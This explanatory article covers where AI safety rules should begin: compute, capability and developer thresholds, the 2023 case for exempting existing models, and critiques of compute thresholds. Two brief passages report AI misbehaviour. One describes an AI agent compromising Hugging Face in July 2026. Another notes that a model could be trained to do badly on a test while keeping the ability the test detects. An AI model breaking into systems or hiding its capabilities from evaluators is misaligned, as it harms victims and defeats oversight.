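# Where safety requirements for AI models should begin: size and capability thresholds

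## What is a threshold for safety requirements?

A threshold for safety requirements is a cutoff that determines which AI models or companies are subject to a safety duty, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Governments began setting such thresholds in law and policy in 2023, when a US executive order (since rescinded) required companies to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, imposes extra duties at 10^25 operations, a tenth of that figure.

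Thresholds mostly concern general-purpose models, which can write text, produce computer code, answer scientific questions and do many other tasks, whereas older AI programs each did one job. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. People who agree that frontier models need some safety rules still disagree about where the rules should begin. One proposal sets the threshold above every existing model, so that researchers and small companies can continue their work while evaluators learn how to test models. Its critics doubt that existing models are safe enough to exempt. They also argue that a model can do damage before release, while its developer is still training and testing it.

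### How developers make and use a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the life of a general-purpose model into six stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images or other data. The next stage is pre-training, in which a training program repeatedly adjusts the large set of numbers that make up the model, called parameters or weights, so that the model gets better at reproducing patterns in the data. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

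Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into something people can use. Developers show it worked examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises bad ones. They usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. They therefore start testing long before the product is finished, and may test a partly trained model many times.

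Next, developers combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, filters that block harmful requests, and tools for browsing the web or running code, to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. The thresholds discussed here nearly always apply to the model. Deployment follows and can be internal or external. A company may have its own engineers use a new model well before it sells access to anyone. External release can mean access through a website or a programming interface, which the developer can later restrict, or publication of the weights, which the developer cannot take back. After release, developers monitor how the system performs and update it.

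Outsiders see little of the training, testing and internal use that come before a model's release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies internal deployment as an area where the public and policymakers know especially little. A rule that applies only when a product reaches the market does not cover any of this earlier work.

### A quantity and a value

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested after he vetoed an AI safety bill, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. The rule compares some quantity with a stated value and applies more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Somebody drafting a rule therefore has to choose both what to measure and what value to set, and can get either one wrong.

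Other fields have long used such rules. Under the US Fair Labor Standards Act, a business with less than 500,000 dollars in annual gross revenue falls below the enterprise coverage threshold and is exempt from the Act's record-keeping obligations, which spares small firms a burden. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, US banks with 250 billion dollars or more in consolidated assets count as "systemically important" and get closer attention from the Federal Reserve. This threshold directs the regulator's limited attention to a few very large institutions. AI thresholds are meant to serve both purposes, and people argue about them so much partly because a number that suits the first purpose may suit the second badly.

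Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of thresholds. Most risks vary continuously, but a threshold divides them at a single point. A bank with 251 billion dollars is hardly riskier than one with 249 billion. The measured quantity is also often a proxy for what the rule-maker cares about, chosen because it can be counted.

### How to count training compute

AI rules usually set thresholds in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with the NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second.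 Running at that speed for a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 chips. A real training run would need more, because none keeps its chips at full speed.

Counting the chips is one way to estimate training compute. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes it: multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, by their peak speed and by the share of that peak they actually achieved. The other way starts from the design of the model and needs only two figures:

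C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Computing a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

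The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's technical report, applies the formula this way to its own mixture-of-experts models.

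Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Then C is 6 × (10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a threshold of 10^25. If the developer used 20 trillion tokens instead, C would be 1.2 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The model would cross it at about 16.7 trillion tokens. Both models would have the same design, and the calculation doesn't show whether the second could do anything dangerous that the first could not.

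The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to total training compute. One worked example in the guidelines, a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A model more than six times its size, with 3.8 billion parameters but only 3.3 trillion tokens, took a little over half as much.

Existing models fall on both sides of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The larger of the two models in *Thomson* took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train by its developer's estimate, less than a twentieth of the threshold. *Neu*, a German trade article in Digital Magazin, cites an Austrian regulator's estimate of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 405B, whose weights Meta published. For a model with 405 billion parameters, that implies roughly 15.6 trillion tokens of training data.

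These figures are estimates, and the European Commission (2025) accepts any method that a developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. With that margin, the true value in the 15-trillion-token example could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. A developer could therefore report in good faith that its model is below the threshold when it is above it.

Regulators must also decide which operations count toward the total. The European Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer uses a model to generate 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes compute for purely diagnostic work, including evaluations, and for failed experiments that taught the engineers something but did not contribute to the model. Heim and Koessler argued for counting only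 pre-training compute, on the grounds that the known statistical relation between compute and performance is based on pre-training and that later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. Their argument was reasonable in 2024 but is weaker now that post-training has become a larger source of improvement.

### Kinds of line

Under a compute threshold, duties apply to models whose training took more than a stated number of operations. Developers can estimate a model's operation count before training begins, so they know early whether the duties will apply.

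Under a capability threshold, safety requirements apply once tests show, or cannot rule out, that a model can do a specified dangerous task, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software that hospitals or power companies run. The US limit on lead in children's products is similar in that it depends on a laboratory test of the product, regardless of what the product cost to make. Capability tests can be run only once there is a model to test.

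A developer threshold depends on the company's revenue, research budget or headcount. Regulators can also combine these measures or add others, such as the number of people who use a model. Each measure has defects, and regulators have often settled for whichever one they could observe in time.

Thresholds can also be fixed or relative. A fixed threshold, such as the EU AI Act's 10^25 figure, stays the same until someone changes it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the Act allows updates to the figure but contains no automatic formula for making them. A relative threshold is defined by distance from the frontier, so it rises as the best models improve. The Act also contains a relative threshold. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities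 as those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced models. A model above the 10^25 figure is presumed to have reached that level.

A relative threshold covers the leading models whether or not they are dangerous, and it can miss a model that lags far behind but can still cause harm. Safety depends on a model's absolute capability, which is what it can do in the world regardless of its rank, as well as on who has access to it and how well other people can defend themselves.

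### From notification to prohibition

A threshold does nothing until a rule-maker attaches a duty to it. In rough order of weight, the candidates are these:

1. Notification: the developer tells a regulator that the model exists or is on its way. In the EU this falls due within two weeks of the model meeting the compute line or of the developer expecting it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.
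2. Publication: the developer makes its safety plan or its test results public.
3. Testing: the developer must run dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm.
4. Outside audit: someone independent of the developer checks the tests or the company's conduct. Legislators in Illinois and New York were considering annual audits of this kind when Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025.
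5. Certification: a regulator or an approved body formally finds that a model, a developer or an evaluator meets a standard. Where the law makes this a condition of going ahead, it works as a licence.
6. A bar on training or release.

This order is only rough. A thorough testing duty can cost more than a perfunctory certificate, and a regulator that imposes light duties may still hold strong powers in reserve. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. These are remedies for particular cases, and a model is not barred from the European market simply for crossing the 10^25 threshold.

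*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. The four that give figures for training compute would all prohibit training above a limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three of them add a lower threshold, at a hundredth of that limit, above which a developer would need a licence or would be monitored. The strictest ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute at which the EU begins to require risk assessments. The same threshold can be lenient for a ban but strict for a reporting requirement, so it makes little sense to call it high or low before knowing what it triggers.

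Duties can also apply in sequence. Heim and Koessler would use compute as a cheap initial filter to decide which models get closer scrutiny. A developer whose model crossed the compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results would help decide which safeguards the model needs.

### Duties to evaluate, and safeguards on evaluating

Most of the duties above concern what a developer must find out, report or prove. A threshold can also trigger protections for the evaluation work itself, and people discussing AI testing often don't distinguish these protections from the developer's duties.

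A duty to evaluate a model requires someone to test, for example, whether it can break into computer networks. Evaluators try to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation, by writing better prompts, supplying hacking tools, giving it many attempts and sometimes training it further for the task. If they succeed, their own machines are running a model that can attack networks. Safeguards on the evaluation determine whether the test machines can reach the internet, who can copy the weights, who monitors the run and how quickly someone can stop it.

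*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes the kind of incident such safeguards have to prevent. In July 2026, an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use to share their work. If an agent did the same thing during a test of its hacking ability, better containment might protect the victim, but a legal duty to evaluate would not, because the evaluation would already be under way.

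The two requirements also differ in timing. A developer can satisfy a duty to evaluate at any point before the deadline, which may be the day of release. Safeguards on evaluation have to be in place before the first hazardous test, so a rule that required them only after a test had proved the danger would apply too late. The two requirements can therefore have different thresholds. Someone could exempt every existing model from certification and still want strict containment whenever anyone tests one of those models for its ability to attack.

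## Why exempt systems that already exist?

The proposal to exempt existing models from licences, audits or certification goes back to at least 2023. Most of the reasoning behind it appears in an essay, a set of White House commitments and a long research paper, all from that year. The leading AI companies were involved in all three.

### The texts of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI published a short essay on superintelligence, meaning future AI well beyond human level. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect, audit and restrict any project above some threshold of capability or computing resources. Companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" would be free of such regulation, including "burdensome mechanisms like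 licenses or audits". The essay gave no number for the threshold. Altman and his colleagues thought current systems posed risks on a par with those of other internet technologies, and they worried that applying similar standards to much weaker systems would draw attention away from superintelligence. They accepted that the risks of existing AI needed mitigation too.

Two months later the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. One was a promise of red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits any commitment that mentions particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". OpenAI's copy, *Moving AI governance forward*, gives the example of models more powerful than any then released.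 GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2 were among the models that set that frontier, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023). The commitments that mentioned particular models therefore did not cover the best products on sale when the companies made them. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, called the announcement notable for explicitly targeting "frontier models", which here meant models beyond the existing frontier.

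In a second round in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead compared each new model with the most advanced one the same company had already produced. The commitments would therefore cover a company's next improvement even if the new model still trailed GPT-4, but its existing models stayed exempt.

The fullest version of the case is in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose 24 authors came from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper judged that deployed models did not yet appear to have severely dangerous capabilities, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon, but that the next generation might. It proposed reserving licensing for the highest-risk activities and suggested initially exempting all models trained with fewer than about 10^26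 FLOP. It estimated that a training run of that size would cost roughly 100 million dollars or more in computing alone.

They were more concerned about existing models than the exemption suggests. They thought that risk assessment, outside scrutiny and monitoring after release were probably appropriate for these too, and that self-regulation was probably not enough even for the best models of the day. Their paper supports exempting existing models from licensing much better than it supports exempting them from testing.

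### The argument in five premises

Put together from these texts and later defences, the argument runs as follows:

1. Existing models carry risks that ordinary law can handle.
2. New severe dangers will appear first in models more capable than any that exist.
3. Compliance has fixed costs, which weigh most on small firms, academics and open-source projects.
4. The science of evaluation is too young to certify anything, and it matures through work on models that people can freely study.
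5. Regulators have few staff and should spend their time on few models.

Licences, audits and certification should therefore begin above the most capable models already in use.

The five premises support different parts of the case for the exemption, and someone can favour it without holding them all. Compliance costs and scarce regulators are reasons to cover few models, but not to leave out the leading ones, because a threshold just below the leaders also covers few. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, both of which existed when legislators adopted the Act. To exempt those two as well, a legislator needs a further reason to think that they pose little danger or that testing them would achieve little.

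### Can ordinary law handle the risks?

In a negligence claim, someone hurt by a model's bad advice would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care and that the harm was foreseeable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* suggests that a company's public safety promises, including those made to the White House, might help establish such a duty. A court might also treat a large amount of training compute as a sign that the developer should have expected a powerful model. Consumer law could apply to a company that makes misleading claims about its product. The article also warns that judges have no special knowledge of AI and that courts in different places may disagree.

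All of this happens after the harm. Anderljung and colleagues would regulate a model's development in advance only where the possible harm is too serious for later remedies to be enough. Their example of a severe risk is an assistant that can design a new pathogen and order its manufacture without human help. A developer can compensate the victim of a botched financial transaction, but could not compensate the victims of a pandemic.

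So the first premise depends on whether existing models can contribute to harm on that scale. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a sensible test, which counts a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk above what it would be without the model. GPT-4 seemed to pose little danger by that test. In late 2024, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that asking models available at the time for help with a bioweapon or a catastrophic cyberattack yielded little more than a Google search.

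The premise was reasonable in 2023, though the evidence for it was thin. Anderljung and colleagues noted that testers had explicitly checked for dangerous capabilities in some cases, citing the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's report on its model's risks. But they also admitted that "we even lack certainty about the capabilities of existing systems".

### Do new dangers appear first at the top?

The case for looking at the largest models rests on how abilities have appeared in the past. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recounts that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that scores jumped once training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If dangerous abilities appear in the same way, a model trained with more compute than any before it is the most likely to have one.

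Some researchers consider these jumps an artefact of scoring. A model's answers to sums may get steadily closer to correct, but it scores zero until it gets one exactly right, so smooth progress looks sudden. Anderljung and colleagues replied that people often care about the all-or-nothing measure, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. The case for the exemption doesn't depend heavily on this dispute, since larger general-purpose models tend to be more able on either view.

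Specialised models are a more serious problem for the premise, which holds, at best, for general-purpose models. Researchers set MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least. It produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. Such programs can need very little training compute. Anderljung and colleagues left them out of their definition and recommended more targeted rules. The rescinded US executive order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

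Existing general-purpose models can also become more capable after release. Users find better prompts, connect the model to tools or train it further on a narrow task. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that many such methods improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Five times that is 10^26 FLOP, the level below which Anderljung and colleagues suggested a blanket exemption. A GPT-4-class model could therefore become as capable as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and still be exempt.

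Capabilities also don't stay exclusive to the leading models for long. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had trained a better model within about seven months. When Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023, users posted them on public websites within a week. Dangers may well appear first beyond the frontier, so regulators can look there for early warning, but that doesn't mean models below the frontier will remain safe to ignore.

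### Who can afford to comply?

If testing and documenting a model cost two million dollars whatever its size, that would add 2% to the cost of a 100-million-dollar training run, but it would be four times the entire budget of a university group with 500,000 dollars to spend on its project. These figures are invented, but any requirement with a large fixed cost takes up a larger share of a smaller budget.

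A high compute threshold spares small developers without anyone having to identify them. Belfield expected the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars, which no academic group, start-up or open-source project could raise, and he thought compliance would cost a small fraction of that. Transformer compared this with testing every new model directly for dangerous capabilities, regardless of size. That would catch a few models that a compute threshold misses, but developers would have to pay for thousands of evaluations of models that predictably pose no such risk, and many start-ups would not survive the expense. Anderljung and colleagues also worried that heavy rules could burden research on making AI reliable and safe, which the rules ought to encourage.

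This premise is convincing for expensive duties but much weaker for those that take little work, such as a short notification form, which a university group can fill in. It is also an argument for protecting small developers, so it does not support exempting the leading models of 2023, whose developers were not small.

Open-source projects would be exempt from slightly less than the argument implies. Someone could publish a model trained just below the threshold, and someone else could train it further until its total training compute exceeds the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues therefore considered minimal requirements on publishing the weights of models one or two orders of magnitude below any threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, those requirements might begin at 10^24, so open projects with fairly large models would still face some regulation.

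### Can evaluators certify anything yet?

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests leading models. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written between the Seoul AI summit of 2024 and February 2025, describes the science as "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify with confidence that a particular system is safe. The institute still regarded evaluations as a critical way to check companies' claims and encourage improvements.

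The main difficulty is elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. A tester who gets no dangerous help from a model may have asked badly. The institute said it had a long way to go before it could claim to match what a well-motivated attacker might achieve. Testers therefore learn much less when a model fails to break into a test computer than when it succeeds, which shows that it can.

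Anderljung and colleagues found similar faults in 2023. They wanted evaluations that worked consistently across models, depended less on the evaluator's judgement, cost less and gave a stronger indication of danger. A certifying body that had to rely on the existing tests would either refuse almost everyone or approve models on weak evidence. They also feared that premature rules would lock in immature methods.

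This premise applies just as much to models above the threshold. Evaluators who cannot certify GPT-4 cannot certify its more capable successor, and a false certificate for the successor would do more damage. Defenders of the exemption must therefore also argue that the science will have matured by the time models cross the threshold. That may happen, but it depends on evaluators improving faster than models do. The same immaturity also undermines the first premise, because people who cannot show that a model is safe cannot show that existing models are mild enough to exempt. They can instead point out that many people had used the released models without a catastrophe, but that experience is much less informative about new tools and determined attackers than about past use.

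The claim that evaluation improves when people can study models freely is better supported. The AI Security Institute built its baselines, the reference scores it compares new results with, by periodically running its tests on publicly available systems. It has also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Anderljung and colleagues valued openly released models partly because they let academics study larger systems than they could otherwise afford. If publishing such a model required a certificate, evaluators might have fewer to practise on.

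Still, the institute says that good tests need more than ordinary public access. It asks developers for a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, and regular conversations with the engineers who know the model best. Researchers can arrange some of this themselves when the weights are public, but with a closed model they need the company's cooperation. Exempting the company from certification doesn't give researchers a right to that cooperation.

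### How many models can a regulator examine?

*The Role of Compute Thresholds* counted two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 when it was published. The institute's lightest tier of testing is automated, but it still takes one to two weeks per model, including the time staff need to check and report the results. One team testing 200 models in sequence would need roughly four to eight years. Belfield expected regulators to concentrate on five to ten companies, each capable of one or two frontier training runs a year. That would mean five to 20 models a year, which the same team could test at the lightest tier in five to 40 weeks.

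The comparison is crude, because automated tests can run side by side and a regulator can hire more people. But it shows why the level of a threshold matters to the regulator as well as to developers. Anderljung and colleagues added that a regulator without enough expertise depends on the companies for information and may end up serving their interests. Spreading a few experts over hundreds of models would increase that risk.

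The institute concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best available, while acknowledging that it could miss others that pose a risk. Its practice supports examining few models, but its focus included models that only match the best available, which the White House commitments of July 2023 did not cover.

### What about harms that are already happening?

An opposing objection is that focusing on severe future dangers takes attention away from the harms of current systems. Transformer defends compute thresholds but concedes that they do little about sexual images made without consent or racial bias in AI models.

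Defenders reply that rules on use should address such harms. The same ability to alter a photograph can serve an art project the subject agreed to or a campaign of harassment, and the developer cannot know during training how it will be used. A law against making or distributing abusive images applies regardless of the model's size. OpenAI's essay and Anderljung and colleagues both paired the exemption with a call for action on present risks.

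The reply works well when the wrong is something the user does, but less well for bias. An employer who screens applicants with someone else's model may be unable to examine how it came to favour some of them, so rules on use then depend on information from the developer. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments consider immediately giving regulators more insight into AI development, partly because this could help with the harms of existing systems. A duty to disclose costs far less than a licence, and a legislator could impose it on models that need no licence.

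### Who gains from the exemption?

In July 2023 the Hawaii Tribune-Herald reported that some experts and newer competitors suspected the regulation under discussion would favour "deep-pocketed first-movers" led by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, because smaller companies could not afford to comply. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had just gone beyond the White House pledge by endorsing licences for highly capable models.

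The exemption for small developers is an answer to this charge, because those below the threshold face no burden and the heavy duties fall on the companies that proposed them. But a challenger that wants to catch up must eventually cross the threshold, and it would then need permission for work that the established companies did freely when they built their existing models. Meanwhile, those companies could keep selling the exempt models.

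Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked for such companies, acknowledged much of this. They warned that licensing could concentrate power in licensed companies, and that regulators who rely on industry expertise might gradually adopt the industry's views. They recommended subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, and said that any government should seek detailed advice from academics and civil society before implementing the paper's proposals.

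A company's interest in a proposal affects how far its evidence can be trusted, even if the proposal is right. Anyone can check the claim that a fixed cost weighs most on small firms. The claim that GPT-4's risks were mild was much harder for outsiders to check, because it rested partly on tests run by the company that sold the model.

### When existing systems stop being mild

OpenAI's 2023 essay exempted "today's systems" because of what they were like in 2023, and that reason doesn't by itself justify exempting the models of late 2026. The White House clause is ambiguous in a similar way, because "the current industry frontier" could mean a fixed set of models, GPT-4 and its contemporaries, or whichever models are most advanced at the time. On the second reading, each new generation becomes the baseline for the next, and more capabilities become exempt without anyone having decided that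 they are harmless.

Some defenders avoided this problem by tying the exemption to test results. In 2024 Transformer proposed a threshold between the compute of GPT-4 and the expected compute of GPT-5, with tests for every model above it. If testers found nothing dangerous at that level, the regulator could raise the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues considered a related rule that would exempt any model expected to perform worse than one already shown to lack dangerous capabilities. They noted that this rule would be hard to apply because a model with less training compute may use a better algorithm or better data. Both proposals exempt a model because someone has tested it or a more capable one, regardless of its age.

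The premise about ordinary law has weakened the most since 2023. The agent that compromised Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that at least some existing models could break into a real company's systems. OpenAI has also changed its position, and by September 2026 it was calling for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" in the United States, with common requirements for testing and independent assessment.

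The next new danger may still appear first in a model beyond the frontier, but that no longer justifies setting the threshold above every existing model. Such a threshold would now exempt models already known to have at least one dangerous ability. The premises about compliance costs and regulators' time still hold, and a rule can take both into account by covering only a handful of leading developers.

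The doubts about certification are harder to interpret. The institute was cautious because of problems with elicitation, which does not get easier as models become more capable. But mistakes can now do more harm. When models could do little serious damage, a legislator could wait for better tests at little risk. If a model may be able to attack computer networks, the lack of a trustworthy certificate is a reason to restrict access to it and monitor its use while the tests improve.

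## What should be measured: the model, its cost or its developer?

A rule aimed at a handful of leading developers needs a way to identify them. Bommasani and colleagues group possible metrics into four families: properties of the developer, such as its revenue; the computation or money used to build the model; properties of the model itself, such as its test results; and the model's impact once people use it. Rules in other fields already use similar metrics. US employers with ten or fewer staff, for example, are exempt from keeping some injury records, and the EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

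Bommasani and colleagues would start from the purpose of the rule. A legislator who wants to spare start-ups might look at headcount or revenue, and one who worries about misuse might look at what models can do in tests. They then put three practical tests to any metric:

- When does its value become known? A developer can hardly follow rules on handling training data if it learns that they apply only after release.
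- How well can people measure it? If they disagree about the method, the rule may stall.
- Can outsiders verify it? An earlier AI rule in New York left companies to decide for themselves whether it covered them, and the result was widespread "null compliance", in which nobody outside could tell an exempt company from one that was breaking the rule.

The table applies these tests to the main candidates. In the last column, the ratings for parameters, compute, test results and users come from a first-pass ranking by Heim and Koessler. They did not rate the other three candidates, so those ratings are rougher judgements.

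| Metric | When the value becomes known | Ease of measurement | Outside verification | Link to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Before training | Easy | Easy if the weights are public | Low to medium |
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Good, given agreed counting rules | Possible for whoever runs the chips | Medium |
| Training cost in money | Before training, as a budget | Uneven, because firms pay different prices | Requires the accounts | Medium at best |
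| Risk-test results | During or after training | Difficult | Possible with access to the model | Medium to high |
| Number of users | After release | Easy for a hosted service, hard for published weights | Partial | High for some risks, low for others |
| Developer's revenue | Yearly | Good | Requires the accounts | Low |
| Developer's AI research spending | Yearly, or from plans | Fair, given a legal definition | Requires the accounts | Low to medium |

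### Why parameter count misleads

People often describe models by their number of parameters, which anyone can count if the model is published. But this number can be a poor guide even to a model's size. The French developer Mistral (2026) lists Mistral Large 4 at 1.05 trillion parameters, of which only 52 billion, about one in 20, are active at a time. Gerke's *Large 4* put the active number at about 49 billion when the company previewed the model in October 2026. The model has a mixture-of-experts design with 128 specialised subnetworks, or "experts". At each step it uses four of them plus one shared expert, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

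Llama 3 405B has well under half as many parameters as Mistral's model. But it is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, so by the formula C ≈ 6ND each token of training takes nearly eight times as many operations as it does for Mistral's model. A regulator who put the Mistral model's total parameters into the formula, instead of its active ones, would greatly overestimate its training compute. If Mistral had trained it on ten trillion tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, the estimate would be 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times the European threshold, instead of about 3.1 × 10^24, which is below it.

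Neither the total number of parameters nor the number of active parameters reflects the amount of training data, and developers can manipulate both. Heim and Koessler point out that developers can prune a trained model, deleting parameters that contribute little, without necessarily making it less capable. A company could therefore avoid a rule based on parameter count by training a large model and pruning it to below the threshold.

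### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler think training compute is the most suitable metric for a first look at general-purpose models, mainly because it is linked to risk. Training reduces a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Researchers have found that loss falls fairly regularly as compute grows, in patterns called scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage when misused, and more people rely on them, so their failures matter more.

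The other reasons are practical. Compute is a single number that a developer can estimate before training starts, early enough to protect an expensive model's weights from theft during training. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute was used without seeing the training data or the model's design. Compute also tracks cost. At the fairly optimistic 2024 rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, the chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and those for 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts most small organisations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) also argues that regulators' work was easier when scale drove progress, because they could follow the leading companies by tracking scarce chips and energy.

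One argument for compute thresholds is that evading them removes some of the danger, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold while using the same methods ends up with a weaker model. Test scores lack this property, because a company could train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the ability the test was meant to detect.

Heim and Koessler still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Suppose, for illustration, that each were 0.8 and that compute affected risk only through this chain. In a simple linear model, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

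### Hooker's case against

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and is changing too fast, to support compute thresholds. She found no published justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over some other number. No model deployed at the time met the US threshold, so the rule was based on a belief about future models and did not cover those already in use. Supporters had intended to exempt existing models, but they still needed to explain why danger should begin at 10^26 FLOP.

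Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that outperform large ones. Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. On a public leaderboard for openly available models, the best scores among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. These comparisons weaken the case for parameter thresholds more directly than the case for compute thresholds, since a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. But Hooker also describes improvements that need little or no extra training compute, such as better data, access to search tools, and letting a model work through a problem in steps before it answers.

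She also has doubts about prediction. Scaling laws describe loss fairly well, but a regulator needs to know when a model will become able to do something dangerous. Coding ability has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have been far more erratic. Researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires training another model.

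Developers can also evade a threshold in FLOP, and the threshold can be a poor guide to risk. Hooker noted that a developer could avoid the US order's lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. The biological model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded that threshold sixfold, yet it did not appear to pose a decidedly different risk from earlier ones. Two models with the same compute also count as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training.

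### Does a filter answer her?

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant challenges but misjudges what the thresholds are for. They propose using compute only as an initial filter to select models for closer examination, which is mostly how the US and EU rules of the time used it. A crude measure is good enough when the duty it triggers is easy to meet. If a model proves harmless on examination, its developer can drop any unnecessary precautions.

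The reply works for harmless models above the threshold but is much weaker for dangerous models below it, because the filter excludes them from examination. Heim and Koessler would catch some of them with separate rules for specialised models, and add capability tests or user numbers as compute becomes less informative. They expected any such change to be gradual.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Both models also did better when given more computing time to answer a question, and training compute doesn't reflect that improvement. By 2025 industry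 observers thought post-training used 10 to 20% of a model's training compute, up from about 1%. Hooker's warning now looks better founded than the expectation of slow change. But an incomplete filter can still be useful. Bommasani and colleagues reached a similar view, that if regulators use compute thresholds at all, they should use them as an initial filter and never alone.

Hooker proposed that regulators specify exactly how to count FLOP, and that they combine compute with other measures, including tests for whatever dangers concern them most, in an index of risk. She also proposed replacing the fixed threshold with a percentile, so that each year the top 5 to 10% of models on the index receive extra scrutiny. The EU's poverty threshold moves in a comparable way, because it is set at 60% of median income.

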